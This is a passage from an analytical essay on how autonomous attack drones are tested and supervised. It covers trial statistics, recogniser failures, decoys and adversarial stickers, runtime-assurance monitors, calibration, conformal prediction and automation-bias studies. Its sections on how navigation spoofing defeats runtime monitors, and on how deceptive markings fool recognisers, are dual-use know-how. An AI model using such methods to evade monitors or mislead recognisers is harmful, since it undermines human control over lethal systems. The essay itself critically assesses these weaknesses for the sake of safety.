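In developmental trials, the maker and the military office buying the drone fly the complete drone to find faults and check it against its specification. Engineers stand nearby, often choose what weather to fly in, and repair the drone between flights. In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the drone in conditions meant to resemble combat, ideally against an opposing team that hides and jams signals. These trials reveal problems that engineers work around without noticing, such as a menu that a tired soldier misreads.

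Even a good operational trial leaves out most of what determines the rate of false engagements. Testers can't responsibly release an armed drone over an inhabited town to count the civilians it attacks, so they use parked cars, dummies, and actors facing unarmed drones, and they know in advance where all of them are. As a result, trials on a test range can simulate tanks fairly realistically, but civilians much less so.

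### What a demonstration can establish

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once. To estimate how often it does so, testers must decide beforehand what counts as success and report every attempt. If a company films ten attacks and releases only the film of the one that worked, it looks the same as a film from a company that succeeded on its first try.

A widely reported demonstration took place in Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026 as part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, with software from Scaleout. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that people set the parameters and pressed a button to start the mission. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable of the objects it had found, flew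 to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds.

By the usual definitions, this was an attack by a lethal autonomous system, since no person selected that particular vehicle. But a pilot stood by to take over, and the drone stayed connected throughout, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The software could work without the link, but the link allowed people to stop a bad attack, which they could not do on a mission where jamming had cut the drone off. TechRadar also notes that BAE's own release about the three-day event does not mention the strike.

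The published timings describe one mission. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. The demonstration is good evidence that target selection can run on a small drone, but almost no evidence of how often it picks the right target.

Scaleout's February article gives more technical detail about an "arctic strike demonstration" in Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The temperature was −18 °C, and the system was built to find missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Scaleout reports that the software took about 30 milliseconds to process an image. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that time. By averaging estimates from many images, the software located targets to within one or two metres. Averaging works well against random jitter, but it would not correct the mistake about the car,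 because the same mistake would occur in every image.

According to the article, heavy fog also "challenged" the recogniser, but the article does not report how many vehicles the recogniser missed or what else it labelled as a vehicle. When the drone loses sight of its target, as it might in fog, it flies to the target's last known position and resumes the attack once the recogniser reports a target with enough confidence. Scaleout gives no figure for how often this is the original target. It almost always would be on a nearly empty range, but might well not be on a road with traffic.

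The American company Auterion demonstrated five small quadcopters on a farm in Maryland in 2026. According to RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster summarising a Bloomberg report, the drones took off and formed a V. The operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone a different part of it. The drones then flew to the tank on their own and hit its side one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives.

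The five attempts were not independent, because the drones ran the same software and attacked the same tank within moments of each other. If they had been, five hits out of five would rule out a hit rate below 55%. The demonstration tested terminal guidance at a range from which the operator could see the target. It did not test target selection, because the operator had already chosen the target. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that a person currently has to confirm any target the software selects, though a system without that step is technically possible. His company also claims thousands of autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but combat claims need a different kind of checking.

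Auterion had already used live warheads in January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida. In its release, Auterion (2026) reports that one operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets at the same time. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance. Auterion says the event proved swarm tactics are "operational, not theoretical" and describes the setting as contested and realistic.

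The targets were inflatable tanks, according to a picture caption in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Inflatable tanks are sensible targets for testing a warhead's aim because they are cheap. But armies also put them in fields to draw enemy fire, so in combat the three hits in Florida would have been wasted on decoys.

Percentages can make such small samples look stronger than they are. Swarm Aero (2026), a company that makes software for commanding groups of drones, announced "100% live-fire target hits" after a US Navy exercise in Key West. The release gives the sample size, which many companies omit, as three out of three. A system that hits 37% of the time has a 5% chance of hitting three out of three. The start-up Scout AI published an even smaller sample from a closed test in California. According to TechSpot, a person entered a command, a large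 AI model divided the mission among smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones, and a drone located and destroyed one target.

### The Swarm Forge trials

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme is meant to move drone swarms from such demonstrations to military units. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked companies for swarms of at least four drones that could complete missions autonomously from start to finish, including finding and attacking targets. The swarms should need little operator intervention but remain under "meaningful human command". The Pentagon wants "validated swarm packages" ready for units within 90 days.

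Ruling out a false-engagement rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a false engagement, or about 33 a day for 90 days, with no time left to build or repair anything. "Validated" on that schedule more plausibly means that the drones can work together and that soldiers can operate them, which is useful to know but a much weaker claim than that they rarely engage the wrong target.

The Pentagon also wants soldiers to be able to change the recogniser's confidence thresholds and target categories during missions. This could help a unit stop its drones from attacking tractors. But the error rates from a trial may not apply once soldiers change the settings, for example if a unit under pressure lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6. Testers would need to measure both error rates across the full range of thresholds soldiers can select.

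The Pentagon scheduled its second Crucible event for 22 to 26 June 2026 at Camp Blanding. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists the participants, which were chosen from 133 submissions and include Anduril, Helsing and Auterion. Some companies would demonstrate their systems and others would only watch, but all would receive contracts to continue. No public count of hits, misses and false engagements from the event seems to have appeared, so outsiders can't compare the systems or judge their reliability.

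A similarly named exercise, Drone Crucible 26.3, took place at the same base that autumn. ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* reports 82 connected devices and eight video feeds. These figures measure how well units shared information, which may help an operator notice a drone's mistake, but they don't measure how often drones make mistakes.

### Trials that counted flights

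The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap one-way attack drones, has published more numbers. It selects suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, the first of which began in February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that about 100 military personnel took part after only two hours of training. They had to find and attack a stationary target up to ten kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several at once. Each team used up ten drones, and search-and-destroy missions followed.

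Having newly trained soldiers fly the drones was a good choice, because a company's own pilot can hide a drone's weaknesses. Officials later disclosed that only 24% of the drones had reached ten kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

In the qualifiers for the second Gauntlet, 49 companies entered 79 types of drone, with 20 drones per participant. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the main event was to add night flights and more complex urban settings. The programme had also planned GPS denial and jamming, according to DroneXL (2026). Operators then flew 1,858 sorties at Fort Carson, Colorado, with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. Officials announced that all 11 types evaluated at long distance had reached 15 kilometres.

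The 24% and 100% figures may count different things, the first being a share of drones and the second a share of types. A type could reach 15 kilometres on one flight, crash on nine others and still count among the 11. The drones probably improved, since the worst companies had dropped out and the others had had months to fix faults, but measuring the improvement would require the number of attempts and failures for each type.

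Each type of drone flew about 81 sorties on average. If one type had flown 81 sorties without a failure, that would rule out a failure rate above about 3.6%, provided that the sorties were independent and resembled real missions. This is useful for deciding which cheap drone to buy, but 81 sorties are far too few to establish a low rate of false engagements, and the published results include no data on false engagements. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, or about 32 for every sortie flown in the competition.

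The Gauntlets also rank companies by points. In the first one, a Ukrainian-connected company finished sixth with 72.9 points. A score can reflect many qualities, so 72.9 points does not mean that a drone succeeds on 72.9% of missions. Soldiers flew the drones, so the hits depended on both the soldier and the drone. Testing how the same drone would perform with software choosing the targets would require another trial.

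### Failures at sea

In August 2025, Reuters gave a rare account of failures in that year's trials of unmanned boats. One drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat struck it, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error.

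In November, the Wall Street Journal reported another failure from that May, also off California. More than a dozen drone boats using software from the American defence company Anduril failed to carry out commands and shut themselves down. The shutdown was a fail-safe, meant to stop a malfunctioning boat from doing something worse. But boats drifting without power are also a hazard, and Navy personnel warned afterwards that lives could be at risk. Anduril responded that it tests often and expects failures, because this is how it improves its products.

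That answer is partly reasonable, since a developer who never sees a failure in trials has probably made them too easy. The boats were early systems and were not attacking anything, so these incidents don't give a failure rate for armed drones. But they show how one fault can stop many machines that run the same software. Testers who count each boat separately would record a dozen failures that may all have the same cause.

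The public evidence from these trials is also skewed toward successes. The companies announced the successful strikes in Florida and Key West, while journalists revealed the failures off California. A success rate estimated from published trials would therefore be too high, and there would be no good way to correct it.

### Recognition under changed conditions

Recognition is easier to test than a whole mission because developers can run the same software on many images. The most informative experiments compare how well the software does on images like those it was trained on and on images that differ from them. A developer might photograph the same vehicles in sun and in fog, or add artificial fog to the sunny photographs. Adding artificial fog keeps everything else in the photograph the same, but it may leave out the water on the lens and the dull winter light that come with real fog.

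In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of experimental US Air Force software trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, the software was right perhaps 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

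If both figures describe the same detections, a commander who trusted the software's confidence scores would expect ten mistakes in 100 detections and get about 75. The loss of calibration is arguably worse than the loss of accuracy, because even a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let most of the mistakes through.

Simpson's account is an anecdote about one program, with no published count of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change hurt performance. But the angle is a plausible cause, and it is a particular problem for loitering munitions. A drone may first see a vehicle from the side, at a distance, and then see mostly its roof during the dive, so its view can shift from familiar to unfamiliar within a single attack.

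In February 2024, Bloomberg published a comparison between soldiers and Maven, a Pentagon system that searches drone and satellite imagery for possible targets and presents them to human analysts. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. In snow, Maven's rate could fall to about 30%.

These percentages are for finding tanks, so we can infer little from them about how often the software would label a bus as a tank. A fair comparison in snow would also need the soldiers' score in snow. Software that finds 60% of the tanks in thousands of images within minutes may be more useful to an army than a person who finds 84% in a few dozen, as long as the person checks the software's results, but nobody can check them on a drone that is out of contact.

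A drone also sees a vehicle more than once. If each look gives a 60% chance of recognising a tank and the looks are independent, three looks give a 94% chance of recognising it at least once. At 30% per look, the chance is only 66%. Extra looks also raise the risk of a false identification. If one positive result is enough to attack, a 2% chance per look of mistaking a tractor for a tank becomes nearly 6% over three looks. In practice the looks are not independent, because conditions such as snow on the tank affect all of them. A per-image figure therefore can't be used directly as a per-mission figure, which could be higher or lower.

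Developers know about these problems. Scaleout states that arctic conditions, camouflage and new types of target will degrade a recogniser that was not trained on them. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a recogniser trained in the desert will not work well in a city. He proposes retraining the software on images that drones collect in the field and releasing several new versions within a single day or operation. Units would share the updates but not their raw images.

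This could shorten the time during which a drone fails to recognise, say, a new kind of camouflage. But it makes testing harder, since a version that exists for six hours cannot undergo weeks of trials. If one unit's data contains fuel trucks mislabelled as missile launchers, retraining may pass that error on to every other unit. Checking each new version against a fixed set of stored images before release would catch some faults, but only in conditions those images cover.

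### Deliberate deception

Unlike snow, an enemy adapts to a recogniser. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes two civilian experiments. In one, researchers put tape on a speed-limit sign so that a Tesla in self-driving mode misread 35 miles per hour as 85. In the other, they stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, and a recogniser classified it as an iPod.

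Either trick would be unlikely to fool a person, so human judgement is a poor guide to what will deceive software. An inflatable tank, however, can fool both people and software. The two experiments are demonstrations in the sense above, because they show that deception is possible but do not measure how often it would work against a moving drone with several sensors.

Even a careful measurement would go out of date quickly, because an enemy who learns which decoy works will use it everywhere, as with the logs on the gun barrels. Testers therefore learn more by giving a hostile team time and freedom to look for weaknesses than by averaging results over a fixed list of decoys. If the team finds nothing in a month, that is only mildly reassuring, because an army at war will keep looking for longer.

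Deception can endanger civilians as well as protect tanks. An enemy might disguise a military vehicle as an ambulance. If developers responded by making the recogniser less likely to rule out ambulances as targets, they would put real ambulances at risk. Misleading data can also distort the intelligence used to plan an attack. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports few civilians in an area. Soldiers acting on the report have no reason to suspect it and may have no time to check it.

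### Known unknowns

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) uses the title phrase to mean failures that are inevitable but that nobody can anticipate individually. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data it was developed with, and war constantly disrupts all four conditions. Armies can therefore be sure that some failures will occur that their trials did not reveal, but they cannot list them in advance.

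Soldiers can guard against a failure they know about. For example, operators can look out for trees if trials show that a camera mistakes them for people. Popular Science contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. If this never happened in a trial, nobody would have reason to doubt the drone until after the attack. In October 2020, an executive at a military sensor company presented a video of software that supposedly distinguished military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. Somebody could investigate that mistake because it was visible on screen, but the same mistake on a drone out of contact could go unnoticed.

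Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of a new kind of failure without knowing what it will be. I. J. Good published a formula for this in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. It divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose 1,000 trials produce 12 failures of nine different kinds, and six of those kinds occur only once. The chance that the next trial produces a new kind of failure is then about 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%. The overall failure rate is 1.2%, so fixing all nine known faults would only roughly halve it.

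This makes part of the unknown measurable, but only for conditions like those in the trials. The 0.6% no longer applies when the drone operates in a different country or against a new enemy. The estimate also depends on someone having noticed every failure and sorted it by cause, which is difficult if the drone destroyed itself.

People and older weapons also fail in unforeseen ways, so Holland Michel's argument does not by itself show that autonomous drones are less reliable. An army could accept unknown failures if it had evidence that they were rare and if their effects were limited, for example over open sea. But a list of corrected faults is not evidence that few faults remain.

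### Who runs the trials

In 2023 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*. Its committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that use AI. The committee recommended that a senior leader take charge of the problem, and argued that testing must continue after a system enters service because both the software and its surroundings change. A recogniser that developers retrain every few hours is an extreme example of changing software.

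Independent testers are important because most other people involved have a stake in the result. The manufacturer wants to sell the weapon, and the office running the programme wants to deliver it on time. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee the most realistic trials of major weapons and report to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

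In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. In his memo he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions which the law did not require and which slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

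Hegseth had a point about overlap, since the Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own organisations for operational testing. But these belong to the services that want the weapons, so having an outside office repeat some of their work is partly intentional. Delay also does harm if soldiers go without a useful drone for a year. Since the cuts, the Pentagon has begun to buy drones by the tens of thousands and aims to have swarms ready for units within 90 days, which leaves fewer independent testers to examine more systems in less time.

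## What can be known while the drone is on its mission

Trials can be used to estimate how often a type of drone fails, but during a mission the operator needs to know whether a particular drone is failing, and early enough to intervene. Evidence can come from the drone's status messages and video, from on-board software that checks the flight path or the camera images, and from a person supervising the attack. The operator learns least when jamming has cut the radio link, which is also when autonomy is most useful.

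According to the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe, a Ukrainian first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by live video, lost its communications link in November 2025 and then used AI guidance to strike a Russian tank that a person had selected. Without the link, the pilot could not see whether the software was tracking the right vehicle or whether anyone had walked up to it, and could not have stopped the attack.

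The length of this blind period depends on the design. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian guidance package for the final 500 metres, which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers in 20 seconds. Russia's V2U drone can select its own targets, and versions from late 2025 had no hardware for external communications, so their blind period was the whole flight. McAuliffe writes that Russia defines human control as the ability to set a weapon's parameters or deactivate it. Operators could not deactivate these versions after launch, so their only control was choosing the settings beforehand.

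### What reaches the operator

Telemetry is the stream of measurements a drone sends back, such as its position, speed and battery voltage. It is good at revealing mechanical trouble. If the voltage falls too fast in the cold, the operator can see that the drone won't last forty minutes. But telemetry repeats any sensor error. If false navigation signals lead a drone off course, it will report a false position.

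Video shows the target and its surroundings, but it needs far more capacity than status messages do. If jamming reduces a link to 1,000 bits per second, a 100-byte status message takes 0.8 seconds to send, while a 40-kilobyte still image takes more than five minutes. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 6.4 kilometres in the time it takes to send the image. Designers can save capacity by sending only a label, a confidence score and a small picture of the object, but the operator may then see a truck clearly and miss the clinic beside it.

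Losing contact with a drone is often only weak evidence that it has crashed, because jamming also silences drones that are still flying. Suppose that 10% of drones have crashed by a certain point in the mission, and that heavy jamming silences 60% of those still flying. Then only about 16% of the silent drones have crashed. If jamming silenced just 2% of the flying drones, about 85% of the silent ones would have crashed.

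Armies can avoid some of this loss by connecting the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind such a cable behind them. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, so on longer missions most checks have to happen on board.

### Runtime assurance

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system during operation and can trigger a safe fallback. In runtime assurance, engineers combine the monitor with two controllers. One is complex and performs the mission, often with software that nobody can fully verify. The other performs only a few basic actions, such as braking and flying the drone back the way it came, so engineers can test it thoroughly or prove that it works.

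Several times a second, the complex controller proposes a command. The monitor calculates where the drone would be after carrying it out, and whether the simple controller could still keep the drone within its limits from there. If it could, the drone carries out the command. If not, a switching rule hands control to the simple controller. The rule normally returns control to the complex controller only once the drone is well inside its limits, because otherwise control could keep switching back and forth near the edge of those limits.

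Suppose a quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second must not cross a boundary, and the simple controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The drone needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If detection and switching take half a second, it travels another 10 metres, and the position estimate may be wrong by up to 30 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 90 metres before the boundary. This calculation doesn't depend on why the complex controller was steering the drone towards the boundary, so it also covers faults that nobody anticipated.

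The monitor depends on the position estimate, so false navigation signals can defeat it, just as they can undermine a proof. Engineers can reduce this risk by comparing the satellite position with one from another source, such as landmarks in the camera image, and triggering the fallback when the two differ by more than 30 metres.

A version of this idea has worked on crewed aircraft for years. The American F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts whether the aircraft could still pull up in time, and at the last moment it rolls the wings level and climbs. The complex controller in this case is the human pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

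The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied runtime assurance to AI in tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI software flew the aircraft within set limits, with conventional flight controls and safety pilots on board as a fallback. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the safety pilots never had to take over, according to DARPA.

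Runtime assurance makes such rapid changes less dangerous, because the limits don't depend on the newest version of the AI. The test record is short. Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, that would rule out only intervention rates above about 13% per flight. The dogfights tested flying against an opponent the team had assigned, so they provided no evidence about whether the AI could distinguish a lawful target from a civilian one.

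A monitor can also trigger the fallback too often. If it checks ten times a second, it makes 24,000 checks in a forty-minute mission. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, independently of the others, 91% of missions will have at least one. The designer can require five alarms in a row, which almost eliminates random false alarms, but the drone travels another 10 metres during the wait of about half a second. Soldiers who lose too many missions to false alarms may switch the monitor off.

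Choosing a safe fallback is harder for an armed drone than for a car, which can usually stop. The drone could fly home with a live warhead if its battery lasts, land where a child might find it, or dive into a field that looks empty. Self-disarming fuses help, but they can fail. The fallback on the drone boats that shut down together off California left them drifting without power.

Runtime assurance can enforce limits on where, when and how a drone flies, because the monitor can measure position, time and speed. It can also block attacks near hospitals whose coordinates somebody has entered, but a moving ambulance has no fixed coordinates to enter. The monitor can't confirm that a recognised target is lawful, because no instrument measures lawfulness. The designer could add a second recogniser to veto attacks on civilians, but it may fail on the same hard images as the first.

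### Confidence scores and calibration

The recogniser's confidence score is the most direct on-board evidence about whether it has identified an object correctly. To measure calibration, developers group test images by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct labels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. For one network that sorted small images into 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points.

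A simple correction called temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.3 points. The network computes a raw score for each label and converts these scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, developers divide all the raw scores by one number, which they choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. If the raw scores are 4 for "tank" and 1 for "tractor", the usual conversion gives a 95% probability of a tank. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers this to 82%. The top label stays the same, so the correction makes the network's confidence more accurate but doesn't prevent any mistakes.

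The correction can fail on images unlike those used to fit it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on images that they had corrupted to varying degrees, for instance by blurring them. When temperature scaling was fitted on clean images, the networks became more miscalibrated as the corruption increased. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better, but calibration still deteriorated. The Air Force software that reported 90% confidence while being right about 25% of the time is a military example of the same problem.

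Calibration can fail even if every image resembles those used to calibrate the recogniser. Suppose half of those images showed tanks. In an area where only 1% of vehicles are tanks, a vehicle that scores 0.9 has only about an 8% probability of being a tank (odds of 9 × 1/99). Developers can adjust the score if they know the share of tanks in the area. The drone can't simply infer that share from how many vehicles it flags as tanks, because many of the flags may be wrong and it has no correct labels to check them against during the flight.

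### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach is to use out-of-distribution detection, which identifies images that differ too much from the training images, and withhold the attack when it flags one. The simplest detector flags images on which the recogniser has low confidence. Others measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The developer chooses a threshold for each detector, and a stricter one catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones.

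A recogniser's confidence is not a reliable measure of how familiar an object is, though. It may have low confidence in its choice between two kinds of tank that appeared thousands of times in its training data, and high confidence that a combine harvester, which never appeared there, is a tank. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure either how uncertain the label is or how unusual the image's features are, and that neither reliably shows whether the image comes from outside the training distribution.

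*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, no method that learns only from familiar examples can in general get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector of unfamiliar cases, however much data it has.

Suppose the training images show armoured troop carriers, and the enemy also uses ambulances of the same model with a red cross on only one side. From the other side, the two look identical. If one such vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a detector that minimises errors should treat an image of the unmarked side as familiar. If nine in ten are ambulances, it should reject the image. The training images are the same in both cases, so the detector can't learn from them which rule is right.

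Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is not learnable in some cases without overlap, when the range of possible unfamiliar images is too wide. But they found conditions under which it is learnable, such as when the number of possible situations is finite and the detector is flexible enough. So detectors can work, but a developer has to justify some assumption about what the drone might meet. Such an assumption is easier to justify for fog and snow than for an enemy who invents new disguises.

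Detecting that conditions have changed is also easier than judging a single image. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar. Among 200 familiar images of different objects, it should flag about ten. If it flags 40, chance is unlikely to be the reason, and a rule set before launch could make the drone stop attacking and return. But one ambulance among 200 ordinary vehicles would not trigger that rule.

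### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. Developers start with labelled calibration images that they didn't use for training. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the recogniser assigned to the true label. With 999 images and a target of 95%, they use the 950th-lowest score as the threshold.

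If this threshold is 0.93, the software includes every label with a probability of at least 0.07. For a new image with probabilities of 0.80 for "tank", 0.15 for "tractor" and 0.05 for "truck", the set is "tank or tractor". A drone programmed to be cautious would attack only if "tank" were the sole label in the set.

The guarantee holds even if the recogniser is poor, provided the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The new image's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. If it is, the set includes the true label. A poor recogniser produces larger sets, so the drone attacks less often.

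However, the guarantee is an average over all vehicles, so it doesn't directly limit the error rate among the vehicles the drone attacks. Suppose 99% of the sets must include the true label, and 100 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks. About 100 sets may then omit the true label. All of these could belong to civilian vehicles that the software labels only "tank". If it also labels all 100 real tanks correctly, half of the attacks hit civilian vehicles, even though the guarantee holds.

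Developers can set a separate limit for civilian vehicles. A limit of 0.1% would allow about ten false engagements among the 9,900. Calibration would require at least 999 civilian vehicles. With fewer, the method can meet the limit only by including the civilian label every time, so the drone would never attack.

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. More precisely, the order in which the cases appear must carry no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. It fails if the drone was calibrated in summer and flies over snow, or if the enemy changes its camouflage. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method for changing conditions that makes the software more cautious after each mistake. The method needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right, but a drone out of contact gets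 no feedback on whether it hit a tank or a bus.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) describes a method that can provide guarantees for several groups of cases or kinds of shift, if developers specify them in advance. A developer with enough labelled images could seek a 99% guarantee in snow and another in clear weather, instead of a 99% average that hides poor performance in snow. Developers still can't get a guarantee for every possible condition without further assumptions, and an army may not have a thousand labelled images of a decoy the enemy built last week.

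### Experiments on human supervisors

If the link works, a person can check the recogniser's result. Automation bias can make this check less useful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), describes this bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts the system. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

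Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 American undergraduates and then 423 adults online. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike can cause. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemy sites and half as civilian ones. One image reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers did not tell them that the robot's opinions were random.

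When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58% of the time and the online participants 67% of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% after disagreement, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%. Someone who ignored the robot would have kept their original accuracy. A student who always gave in would have been right about 28% of the time, because the robot disagreed at random and switching was right only when the first answer was wrong.

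When the robot agreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, even though agreement from a random source carries no information. An army that records both the recogniser's score and the supervisor's confidence may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. That may help, but their participants had already committed to an answer, after taking as much time as they wanted, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

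In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a source that the survey described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, and gave none in some rounds.

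Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people too trusting. But the statistical models had very little power to predict individual decisions, and a switch could be a correction as well as a mistake.

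The participants were also barely better than chance at the task. In five practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5. Following advice can be sensible for people with so little skill. Among people who got every practice round right, the switching rate after AI advice was 18%, compared with more than 25% among those who got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8%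 and 18%.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was human. That is a reasonable response to evidence about reliability. But the study can't show that West Point training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and they were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit.

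Kahn and colleagues report an algorithm aversion rate of about 45% in both groups. This figure is hard to interpret. They counted a trial as aversion if the advice was correct and the person did not switch. The number of cadet trials, 516, is close to the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so the trials appear to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

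*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, studied a larger military sample. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a system that supports targeting decisions. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

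In what appears to be an account of the same work, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias. They caution that this is one study with clear limitations. Extra caution prevents false engagements when the system is wrong but causes missed targets when it is right, so approving fewer strikes doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions.

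### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments with volunteers can show that an effect exists and what strengthens it, but not how often a trained crew would make errors. Holbrook and colleagues write that their memory task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Their participants had no other source of information, had never used the system before and received no feedback. A crew that has spent a month watching a recogniser mislabel tractors may trust it much less than the volunteers did.

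Crews could also do worse than volunteers because they get tired, may be under fire, and may have a commander who wants quick approvals. Training doesn't guarantee against errors, since trained Patriot missile crews were involved in fatal misidentifications in 2003. The experiments may also understate the problem, because much of the advice in them was wrong, whereas a supervisor who has seen 500 correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

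The results still undermine any assumption that a person's approval makes an attack safe, or that people always defer to machines. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests studying when people rely on machines more or less. For a drone, the most useful experiment would test its actual crews with the display they use and a realistic error rate.

### Does the supervisor know anything the machine doesn't?

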